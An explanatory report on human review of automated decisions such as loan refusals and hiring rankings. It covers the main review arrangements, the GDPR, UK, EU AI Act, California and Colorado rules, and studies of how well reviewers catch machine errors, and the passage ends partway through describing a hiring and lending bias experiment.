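# Human Review of Individual Automated Decisions, and the Alternatives of Tiered Review, Appeal and Notice

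## What does it mean for a person to review an automated decision?

An automated decision is an outcome for a particular person that software produces or largely determines. Lenders use such software to refuse loans, employers to reject applicants, universities to flag students for misconduct, delivery platforms to suspend couriers and insurers to deny claims. Human review means that a person looks at the outcome and can change it. Many laws call for this in some form. Human review takes very different forms. At a bank, a loan officer may read every file before any refusal goes out, read one file in fifty, or read a file only when a customer objects. The bank's choice affects how many mistakes it catches, how much staff time it uses and how the customer benefits.

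### One refused application

Suppose a woman applies for a loan of €8,000 on a bank's website. The bank's software gathers her answers on the form, her credit bureau file and perhaps six months of transactions. A statistical model turns this data into a score of 583, which represents an estimate of how likely she is to repay. The bank has set its threshold at 600, so the system records the outcome as a refusal and sends her a letter within a minute.

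Nobody at the bank has seen her name. Yet people shaped the result before she applied, when staff chose the data, bought the model from its developer and settled on 600 instead of 580. (The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on people.) And someone could step in at every later point:

- At the data, an employee could check that the bureau file belongs to her and not to a namesake, and that the software read her income correctly.
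- At the score, a loan officer could read the file and form a separate opinion, perhaps before seeing the number.
- At the threshold, the bank could send everyone between 570 and 630 to a person.
- Between the outcome and the letter, an officer could have to approve the refusal.
- After the letter, she could write back and ask for a person to look again.
- Months later, an auditor could pull a few hundred old refusals and read them. That would probably come too late for her, but it might move the threshold for the next applicant.

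### Four arrangements

In per-decision review, a person checks every applicant's automated approval or refusal before the letter is sent and the decision takes effect.

Under tiered review, the organisation sorts its decisions by stakes, uncertainty or outcome. People then check every decision in some groups, a sample in others and none in the rest. The bank might have an officer read every refusal and every borderline approval, sample the clear approvals and leave small overdrafts to the software. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission, was an early official version of a similar idea. It proposed that organisations place each use of AI on a grid according to how likely and how severe the harm would be. One of its examples is the ride-hailing company Grab, which allocated more than 5,000 trips a minute without human involvement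 because nobody could review them at that speed and a poor match did little harm.

That grid sorts whole systems, but an organisation can also sort individual cases. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, recommends that a welfare system refer a claim to a person when income records contradict what the claimant declared. This approach is weakest at the sorting step, which is often automated too. *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* (Clyde, 2021) points out that on social networks, an AI system selects the posts that human moderators see.

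In an appeal, a person looks at the decision again only if the applicant asks after receiving the decision letter. Applicants who don't ask get no review, and some don't know that they should ask. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, imagines a bank's automated service offering a would-be borrower a loan on terms that look favourable. The borrower goes away content, although the program left out details of the borrower's life that would have earned a larger loan on better terms.

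Notice means telling the affected person that an automated system will be or was used, with or without giving reasons for the outcome. An organisation can give notice before the person applies, in the decision letter, or both. Nobody reopens a file because of notice alone. But an appeal depends heavily on it, because an applicant who doesn't know that software refused her, or on what grounds, has little basis for an argument. Organisations can and do combine individual human review, tiered review, appeal and notice.

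A person is also said to be "in the loop" if no decision can be issued until that person acts, and "on the loop" if the system runs by itself but the person watches it and can stop or change an output. "Over the loop" is a loose term. In its more useful sense, it means that the person sets limits beforehand and audits results afterwards, without watching individual decisions. The PDPC uses "over" and "on" to mean the same thing.

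*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a clearer test, which is whether the decision takes effect if the reviewer does nothing. A loan officer who must approve each refusal is in the loop, because refusals stay unsent if the officer goes home sick. An officer who has an hour to veto each refusal is on the loop, because the letters go out anyway. The distinction holds even if both officers spend the same thirty seconds on the file.

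Per-decision review therefore always takes place before a decision takes effect, while tiered review does so only for some files. Appeal fits this scheme badly because it comes after a refusal has taken effect, but the reviewer can still undo the refusal for that applicant. The after-the-fact reviewer Baum and Laux describe, who reads daily logs or weekly audits, changes only later decisions.

Baum and Laux also count a mandatory signature as a gate, however routine it has become. The loop terms therefore describe a person's place in the process, whether or not the person's review is of any use. A separate term, "meaningful human involvement", refers to review by someone who has the competence, information, time and authority to change the outcome, and who uses them. The legal threshold for meaningful involvement varies by statute.

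### What the reviewer is for

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price criticize policymakers for rarely specifying what a person added to an automated process should do. They list nine possible roles, including slowing the process down and preserving jobs. Four purposes matter most to the person affected by a decision.

The most obvious purpose of human review is to correct errors. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked, and, if they didn't answer, began to take their tax refunds and wages. A later audit found that 93% of the fraud findings made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which a human reviewer took part. The two groups of cases may well have differed, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much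 the reviewers helped, and a 44% error rate is still far too high for an adequate safeguard. Still, after a class action the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination.

Hearing circumstances that the data omit is a different job, because the software may have made no mistake. Crootof, Kaminski and Price give the example of a program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion. For a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, the estimate is useless, and a doctor who knows the patient will set it aside. Similarly, the loan applicant might have had a low income for a year because she was on parental leave, and has since gone back to work. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) connects this purpose with "individual justice", the idea, found in Aristotle, that general rules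 cannot settle every human case. Treating like cases alike was one of the better reasons to automate, but Crootof, Kaminski and Price warn that this consistency is lost if reviewers routinely make exceptions.

Automated decisions also raise a concern about dignity. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments on how people judge the justice of algorithmic decisions, in which participants raised arbitrariness, crude generalisation and indignity. Not everyone accepts that a machine's judgement is demeaning in itself. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky, cited by Crootof, Kaminski and Price, has called the view "neo-Luddite". *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) separates two grounds for letting a person overrule an algorithm. One is that faulty data or unusual facts have made it unreliable in the case at hand, and the other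 is that human judgement is morally superior and more legitimate. Better software weakens the first ground but not the second, so the dispute still matters as algorithms improve.

Finally, a reviewer can be the person who gives reasons for the outcome and takes responsibility for it. Clyde argues that people want decisions that humans can justify to one another, but that companies tend to supply a junior reviewer who carries the responsibility and has no power over the system. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because the employee nearest to the failure absorbs the blame, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

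An arrangement can serve one of these purposes and fail another. An audit of old refusals may remove more errors than anything else the bank does, but it gives no applicant a hearing. An appeals officer who listens patiently to everyone may leave people feeling respected while making the decisions less accurate. Giving applicants honest reasons in a notice treats them as people to whom the bank owes an explanation, but doesn't by itself correct any errors. A compulsory check can serve almost none of these purposes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax records against what welfare recipients had reported and sent out debt notices, staff were formally responsible for validating the notices. According to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review because managers had set targets for volume. Asking whether a system has a human in the loop is therefore of little use until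 somebody has decided what purpose the human should serve.

### Wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals

Software that makes yes-or-no decisions about people can wrongly approve some and wrongly refuse others. Suppose (again the numbers are invented) that 1,000 people apply to the bank, of whom 900 would repay and 100 would default. With the threshold at 600, the software refuses 150 people, of whom 60 would have defaulted and 90 are wrongful refusals. The 850 approvals include 40 wrongful ones, to people who will default. If the bank raises the threshold to 640, it might refuse 250 people, including 75 of the 100 defaulters. Wrongful approvals then fall from 40 to 25, but wrongful refusals rise from 90 to 175. A better model can reduce both kinds of error, while moving the threshold reduces one and increases the other.

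When a bank wrongly approves a loan, it bears the loss and can see it in the arrears. A wrongful refusal harms the applicant instead, and usually nobody notices, because the bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

With the threshold back at 600, an officer now reviews the 150 refusals. The officer reverses 30 of the 90 wrongful ones and, by mistake, 10 of the 60 correct ones. Those 10 are false overrides, and each becomes a wrongful approval. Total errors fall from 130 to 110. The detection rate, meaning the share of wrong automated decisions that a reviewer corrects, is one third for refusals alone but 23% for all 130 errors, because the officer did not review any approvals. A bank that reports only the first figure is reporting accurately, but it omits the errors among those approvals.

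Engineers speak instead of false positives and false negatives, which can be confusing because "positive" means whatever the system looks for. In the EDPS's examples, a false positive in banking is a legitimate payment flagged as fraud, and a false negative in medicine is a missed cancer. Repayment eventually tests a credit score, but for some decisions, such as whether a family illness should excuse a missed deadline, no later event shows who was right. The EDPS notes that in such cases reviewers need criteria for a good decision before anyone can count their errors.

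Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. The officer shows this bias by confirming the refusal because the score is 583, even though a payslip in the file shows twice the income the software used. The EDPS mentions some reviewers who accept outputs because they feel unqualified to challenge a complex system, and others who fear the consequences if they overrule it and it turns out to have been right. If people accept outputs mainly because a machine produced them, the process is effectively automated, and some writers call it "quasi-automation".

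### Where the idea came from

Lawmakers worried about this well before such systems were common. In the 1970s a news report revealed that the French government planned to combine its records on every citizen under a single identifier, in a database called SAFARI. The scandal led to the data protection act of 1978. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) traces the act's history. A government draft of 1976 covered only courts and public authorities, but the final act also covered private decisions. No administrative or private decision that involved an assessment of human behaviour could be based solely on an automated profile, and courts could not base such a decision on an automated profile at all.

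The parliamentary report behind the act raised concerns that still seem current. It examined "crime coefficients" in the United States and acknowledged that human decisions were fallible too, but warned that decisions might lose their humane character and that officials might avoid responsibility when faced with the computer.

Few countries copied the rule until the European Community put a version of it into Article 15 of its 1995 data protection directive. The European Commission gave two reasons for the provision during drafting. The first was that people should be able to take part in decisions that matter to them, and that institutions should not judge them by their "data shadow" alone. The second, set out in a 1992 legislative memorandum, was automation bias: a computer's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", to which a human decision-maker may give too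 much weight.

Article 15 was less strict than the French original. It gave people a right not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing", with exceptions for contracts and decisions authorised by statute. Bygrave observed that a country could comply just by letting people invoke the right, so automated decisions would continue unless someone did. He read "solely" to cover decisions formally attributed to a person but not actively assessed by anyone.

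The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016, carried the rule over into Article 22. During the negotiations, the European Parliament wanted to extend the rule to decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing and to require a human assessment with an explanation, but the final text left out "predominantly". Article 22 added consent as a further exception. Where an organisation relies on consent or on a contract, the affected person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

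The United States approached the problem through consumer credit law. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as Congress amended it in 1976, a lender that turns someone down must send an adverse action notice, and the applicant is entitled to the specific reasons. These duties apply whether a loan officer or a program made the decision, and neither act requires a person to look at the file.

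## When does the law require a person in the decision, and what counts as one?

Under American credit law, a lender must give a rejected applicant reasons whether or not a person reviewed the application. Human involvement matters more under most newer laws, but very few of them require a person to check each decision. More often, they attach duties to decisions made without real human involvement, so an organisation with a competent reviewer avoids some or all of those duties. That gives banks and employers a motive to claim they have such a reviewer, and regulators and courts must then decide whether they do.

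### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR has applied across the EU since 25 May 2018. It covers a case only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing (which includes profiling), and it has a legal effect on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) cites the GDPR's own examples of similarly significant effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and e-recruiting without human intervention.

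If all three conditions hold, the organisation may go ahead only if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Decisions that use data about health, ethnicity or other specially protected characteristics must be based on explicit consent or substantial public interest.

The EU's data protection authorities, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, issued guidelines on the article in 2017 and revised them in 2018. They read it as a prohibition, not just a right that people may invoke, so an organisation without an exception breaks the law even if nobody complains. The guidelines also require human involvement to be meaningful. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and has to consider all the relevant data. If an officer signs off every score, the decision is still solely automated.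 Regulators do enforce the article, and automated decisions of this kind led to an €825 million fine on Uber.

The contract exception applies only where automated decision-making is necessary. Under the guidelines, it isn't necessary if another effective and less intrusive method would achieve the same goal. A bank with forty applications a day would struggle to show necessity, because its staff could decide them. According to the guidelines, though, an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to draw up a shortlist. Whether an organisation may do without human review therefore depends partly on whether that review is feasible.

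In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new wording would start from the cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed, and an organisation could use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The bank with forty applications would no longer have to explain why its staff couldn't read them. In October 2026 Rijo still described Article 22 in its original form and mentioned the Commission's proposal only as an attempt.

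Many lenders buy their scores from a credit bureau, so it can be unclear who makes the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this in December 2023, in a case about the German bureau SCHUFA. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA answered that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The judges wanted to close a gap in which the bureau escaped the article because it formally decided nothing, and the bank couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how the bureau had calculated it.

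The ruling makes a human signature at the bank a weaker defence, because the court looked at how much weight the score carried as well as who signed. The court didn't set a threshold percentage. A lender that refuses 98 of every 100 low scorers is close to the facts of the case. One that refuses 70 is harder to classify, and it could argue that its officers read the files and that most low scorers were bad risks anyway.

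### The United Kingdom since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force on 5 February 2026. An organisation may now generally take significant decisions by software alone if it informs people about the decision, lets them make representations and contest the outcome, and provides human intervention on request. Such decisions are still largely prohibited if they use specially protected data. An organisation also can't justify a solely automated decision by "recognised legitimate interest", a list of public-interest purposes that Parliament approved in advance.

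Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. This puts into UK statute a standard that EU regulators had set out in guidelines. Anyone applying the standard has to consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, published draft guidance on these articles on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 29 May. Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, reports that under the draft, human involvement should be active rather than tokenistic. The draft's non-exhaustive criteria include that the reviewer should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. The criteria may change after consultation, so an organisation relying on them needs to compare them with the final text once the ICO issues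 it.

The draft also rejects the defence that people were involved because they designed the system. The ICO reasons that design takes place before any real decision and can't directly influence a particular outcome. The bank staff who set the loan threshold at 600 therefore don't count as involved in refusing the woman who scored 583. However, the ICO also excludes systems that only apply a rule a person has already set, such as one that accepts or declines payment cards by type, and a credit threshold looks a little like that. The difference is presumably that a card's type is a plain fact, while 583 is a model's estimate of how somebody will behave.

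Whether an effect is significant can depend on the person affected. A frozen bank account may inconvenience one customer but leave another unable to pay rent. The draft encourages organisations to give the safeguards to everyone unless they are confident that they can identify who would be significantly affected and who would not.

The ICO's report on recruitment, published the same day, suggests that employers often misjudge whether a person is making the decision. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the regulator spoke to more than 30 employers. Many described their tools as decision support, but the ICO's evidence suggested that the tools were often making the decisions without meaningful human involvement. The employers volunteered, so they are probably not a typical sample, though employers willing to talk to a regulator are probably more careful than most.

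### Does the EU AI Act require someone to check every output?

Many people believe that it does. The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, regulates "high-risk" systems. They include software for choosing job applicants, grading and admitting students, assessing creditworthiness and deciding on public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people assigned to this have to be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

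- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor how it runs;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in a particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

These are all abilities, so an overseer who can reverse any output but looks at only one in fifty could satisfy every item. Article 26 separately requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not specify how many outputs they must read.

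The general rule does not seem to require a person to confirm every output, because the drafters spelled out that requirement for one use. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, Article 14(5) forbids the deployer to act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift the two-person requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. If the general rule already required someone to confirm every output, the drafters would only have needed to add the second person.

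The belief can still be right about a particular product. Oversight must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context, and a developer may conclude that its tool is safe only if a person approves each result. If the developer writes that requirement into the instructions for use, Article 26 obliges the deployer to follow it. The GDPR also still applies, so a lender could satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act by having a person review a sample of decisions and still break Article 22 of the GDPR with every refusal that nobody read.

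None of the high-risk duties apply yet, because the AI part of the Digital Omnibus postponed them. For the uses listed above, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

### California and Colorado

California and Colorado both start applying rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) on 1 January 2027. California's privacy regulator finalised its regulations in July 2025 under the state's consumer privacy act. Colorado's legislature passed an AI law in 2024 that never took effect, and replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one, *Senate Bill 26-189*.

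California's rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) apply to a system that processes personal information and replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involvement under the regulations, the reviewer must be able to interpret the output and know how to use it, must analyse it alongside any other information relevant to the case, and must have the power to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If the reviewer meets all three requirements, the system isn't ADMT and the duties attached to ADMT don't apply.

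Colorado's law covers technology whose output a business uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The output must also "materially influence" a consequential decision. This means it must be a more than trivial ("non-de minimis") factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for instance by constraining, ranking, scoring or recommending. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

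Suppose a manager at a large retailer is choosing whom to promote. She reads two years of appraisals, interviews the candidates and gives real weight to a performance score from the company's software. In California, she meets the three-part test for a human reviewer, so the state's rules don't cover the software. Colorado's rules do cover it, however well she did her job, because the score helped determine the decision. The results differ because California's test concerns the reviewer's work, while Colorado's concerns the influence of the output, much as the European court in SCHUFA asked how heavily the lender relied on the score.

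The Colorado law defines "meaningful human review" as review by someone who has the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, is trained for the task, and has enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limits and the main factors behind it. The reviewer must also consider the available relevant primary evidence and not default to the system's output. But this definition applies to the reconsideration that people can request after an adverse outcome. Providing such review beforehand doesn't by itself exempt a system from the law.

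The scope differs in other ways too:

| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Businesses with revenue above roughly $28 million, or with data on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or with more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data | Any organisation doing business in the state that deploys a covered system, including small firms and nonprofits |
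| Areas of life | Finance and lending, housing, education, employment, health care | The same, plus insurance, essential government services and public benefits |
| Kinds of decision | Provision or denial of a service or opportunity | Also eligibility, selection, pay, and price differences large enough to limit access |

Colorado's law does not cover fraud prevention, content moderation or advertising. It also excludes tools that an individual uses solely to summarise, organise or route information for human review. That last exclusion may be broad. A language model that condenses each job application into five lines gives no score, but a recruiter who reads only those lines will not see what the model dropped. An employer would find it hard to claim the exclusion if the summary was in effect a recommendation, because the law also requires that an excluded tool produce no inference that materially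 influences the outcome.

Nobody can currently enforce the Colorado law. Only the state attorney general has that power. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the earlier act in April 2026, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). A court order suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

### The dispute over "materially influence"

It is hard to tell whether a score influenced a decision that a person signed, because the evidence is mostly in the reviewer's head. Colorado's attorney general has responded with a presumption that it did, which leaves the deployer to prove that the score didn't matter.

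The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) came out in August with draft rules that offered two candidate standards. Both presumed influence on a decision in certain circumstances and let the deployer rebut the presumption with evidence of independent judgment. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, thought the second would be easier for businesses to satisfy. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, complained that Colorado's threshold was far lower than California's. SIFMA (2026), a securities industry association, asked for a human-involvement standard and argued that software which merely sorts cases for human review doesn't materially influence the decisions. At the department's hearing on 26 October, the privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations urged stronger rules.

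By then an interim draft of 6 October had taken up the second standard. The draft rules would presume material influence if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker had reviewed it, and it was consistent with the outcome. The deployer could rebut this by showing an independent review of substantial information, a hard cut-off applied consistently, or other evidence from the time of the decision. A judgment that the manager wrote down before opening the score would be about the best evidence of that kind, because the score can't have influenced it.

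Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the third condition confuses correlation with causation. Crenshaw argued that the presumption would apply even to a trained reviewer who reaches the tool's conclusion on independent grounds, so the condition "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it". Crenshaw added that businesses would lose their incentive to carry out human review, and that the statute requires an output to affect the outcome, not just agree with it.

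Crenshaw is right that a single match proves very little. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a tool and a manager who never looks at it are each right about 90% of candidates, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 82% of candidates, because both will be right about 81% and both wrong about 1%. If the developer improves the tool until it is right 99% of the time, agreement rises to about 89%, even though the manager has changed nothing.

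But if the manager ignored the 90% tool, she would agree with it twenty times in a row only about 2% of the time, so a run of twenty matches is a fair reason to suspect that she is following it. With the 99% tool, the chance is about 10%, so an investigator would want a longer record before suspecting the same.

A presumption that covers too many tools also has some merit. It decides only whether a tool is covered, and so whether a rejected person gets an explanation and can ask for a review, not whether anyone discriminated. If someone has to produce evidence of how the decision was made, it makes sense to ask the employer, who has the notes, the timestamps and the manager, when the applicant has only a rejection letter. Employers would still have a reason to review decisions as long as a documented review can rebut the presumption, though an undocumented one would do little to help them.

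The attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that seem to drop the condition the Chamber disliked. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the new Rule 6.2, which presumes material influence in hiring if the tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the employer reviews it before or during the decision-making process. The Chamber is unlikely to have wanted this result, because the quoted text doesn't require agreement with the outcome, so a score that the manager read and rejected now raises the presumption too.

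The rebuttal evidence that Staney lists concerns whether the person who decided independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output, and whether they had the time reasonably necessary, the authority to carry out their own review and expertise in the subject. An employer can also point to decisions that went against the output. The Chamber's complaint still has some force here, since a manager with a very accurate tool will have fewer such decisions to show.

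In one of the rules' examples, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the rebuttal fails. As of 3 December, the rules had been adopted but were not yet final.

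### A recruiter who confirms a ranking

In a hypothetical case, a large logistics company advertises for a warehouse supervisor and receives 400 applications, which its software ranks. A recruiter opens the list, sees nothing odd about the first ten names and clicks "confirm", and the software rejects the other 390. She has the authority to change the order but has never used it. For another vacancy, with 40 applicants, her colleague reads every application, writes down a shortlist with reasons and only then looks at the ranking. The colleague knows the tool well and is free to ignore it.

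| Regime | The recruiter who confirms | The colleague who reads first |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated, so the company needs an exception | Outside the article |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Solely automated, but lawful with the safeguards unless the tool used specially protected data | Outside the articles |
| EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | High-risk system, with oversight duties | High-risk system, with the same duties |
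| California, from 1 January 2027 | ADMT, because she analysed neither the output nor anything else | Not ADMT |
| Colorado, from 1 January 2027 | Covered, with no evidence to rebut the presumption | Presumed covered if she saw the ranking before the decision was final, but her notes should rebut that |

Under the GDPR, the company would probably try to rely on the contract exception. That argument looks weak because a few recruiters could read four hundred applications in a week, and the Working Party's example involved tens of thousands. The AI Act row is the same for both because the classification depends on the tool's purpose. The confirming recruiter's habits would still matter under the Act if they showed that the company had assigned oversight to someone without the training or time to do it.

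A third recruiter, who carefully reads the top 50 applications and never opens the other 350, is probably more typical than either. She made the decisions on the 50 herself, but those on the 350 were based on the ranking alone, and her work on the 50 doesn't change that under Article 22 or its UK successor. SIFMA's argument about sorting is persuasive for a lender whose software approves the clear cases and sends all the rest to staff, because the software refuses nobody, but it doesn't help an employer who leaves 350 applications unread.

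## Do reviewers notice when the machine is wrong?

Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that a qualified reviewer with the power to change a decision will not usually notice a bad one. Legal tests for meaningful human involvement assume that the reviewer usually will.

Green collected 41 laws, bills and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Others let an official make the final decision, or require the official's involvement to be "meaningful". Green first argues that people can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they follow wrong advice and tend to override advice in the wrong cases. In several American jurisdictions, judges often overrode a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and they were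 harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Some of the detentions may have been right, since nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released, but the racial difference at equal scores is harder to justify.

The second claim is that these policies make faulty tools look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, if they kept their discretion over the sentence. It upheld one man's sentence because the trial judge would have given the same sentence without the score. Green replies that this defense doesn't apply when a score changes the sentence, and that there is no point in using scores that never do.

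In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe an experiment they ran that bears on this second claim. They asked 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, to predict how other people had done in a maths test from short personal profiles. The students could take an estimate from a person or from a statistical model, and knew that the two were equally accurate on average. When they had to accept the estimate unchanged, 66% preferred the model, and that share rose by 7 percentage points when they could adjust it.

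Letting the students correct the algorithm made it more popular, but their adjustments made the estimates slightly worse. The loss was not statistically significant for the model's estimates. The students were also less likely to adjust an estimate that was far off than one that was nearly right, probably because a profile that misled the model misled them too. A reviewer with the same information as the software will often repeat its mistakes.

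Green would require government agencies to show, before they adopt a tool, that the oversight they propose works, and then to win public approval for it. The first requirement calls for measurement, and researchers have now done a fair amount of it.

### Doctors checking a language model

Medicine offers some of the best recent tests, because many diagnostic questions have a right answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone. They then saw the answer of an assistant that ran on an open language model, along with the passages it cited from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. After judging whether each passage supported the assistant's answer, they could keep or change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8%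 to 82.6%, and only one of the 46 did worse.

The physicians look less impressive as reviewers. The published counts imply that the assistant was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so the physicians would have scored higher if they had copied it every time. Suppose the assistant's answer is the automated decision and the physician's final answer is the review. The decisions then divide like this:

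| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's final answer right | 577 | 31 |
| Physician's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 |

The physicians detected 31 of the machine's 92 errors, about a third. They also wrongly overrode it 67 times, more than twice for every error they corrected.

In 44 of the 61 missed errors, the physician had already given a wrong answer before seeing the assistant's, so deference played little part. Catching those errors would have taken a reviewer who knew more dermatology. In the other 17, the physician started with the right answer and gave it up, and a more independent-minded reviewer could have caught the error.

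A trial of a more accurate system can look reassuring because the system makes fewer errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists read slides with and without AI. The AI's output was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. In 12 readings, the pathologist adopted a wrong output and did harm by the trial's strict definition. That is 0.2% of all assisted readings, but 10% of those in which the AI was wrong and so could mislead the pathologist.

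Randomised trials of general language models are consistent with the dermatology counts. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those who could consult a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who could not, and the difference was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses, whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but physicians with AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone.

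### When does adding a person help?

These results fit a much larger body of experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. They measured each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores. People with AI outperformed people alone by a *g* of 0.53, which puts the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of people without it.

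Only 171 of the comparisons also tested the AI alone. In those, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). Some of the data may be wrong, because AI agents found, read and coded the papers and the researchers checked only small samples of that work. But *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), an earlier analysis by the same team, found the same pattern (*g* = −0.23) across 106 experiments, using almost entirely different studies and mostly older kinds of AI.

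The 2024 analysis also found that people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Cabrera and colleagues found both outcomes in experiments that used the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. At recognising birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

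In more than 95% of the systems in that analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, which is how per-decision review usually works. If a bank's score predicts repayment better than its loan officers do, which is usually why banks buy scores, letting the officers change any outcome will probably reduce accuracy on average. An officer may still improve decisions by using information that the score lacks. The results also varied enormously between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any one bank.

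### Biased recommendations in hiring and lending

A reviewer who can't improve average accuracy might still stop discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). First, 528 members of the public added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of these people, chose whom to hire or lend to, and earned more if the chosen person performed or repaid well.

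Some of the professionals chose without AI recommendations. Others saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers explained the difference beforehand, and warned those given the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

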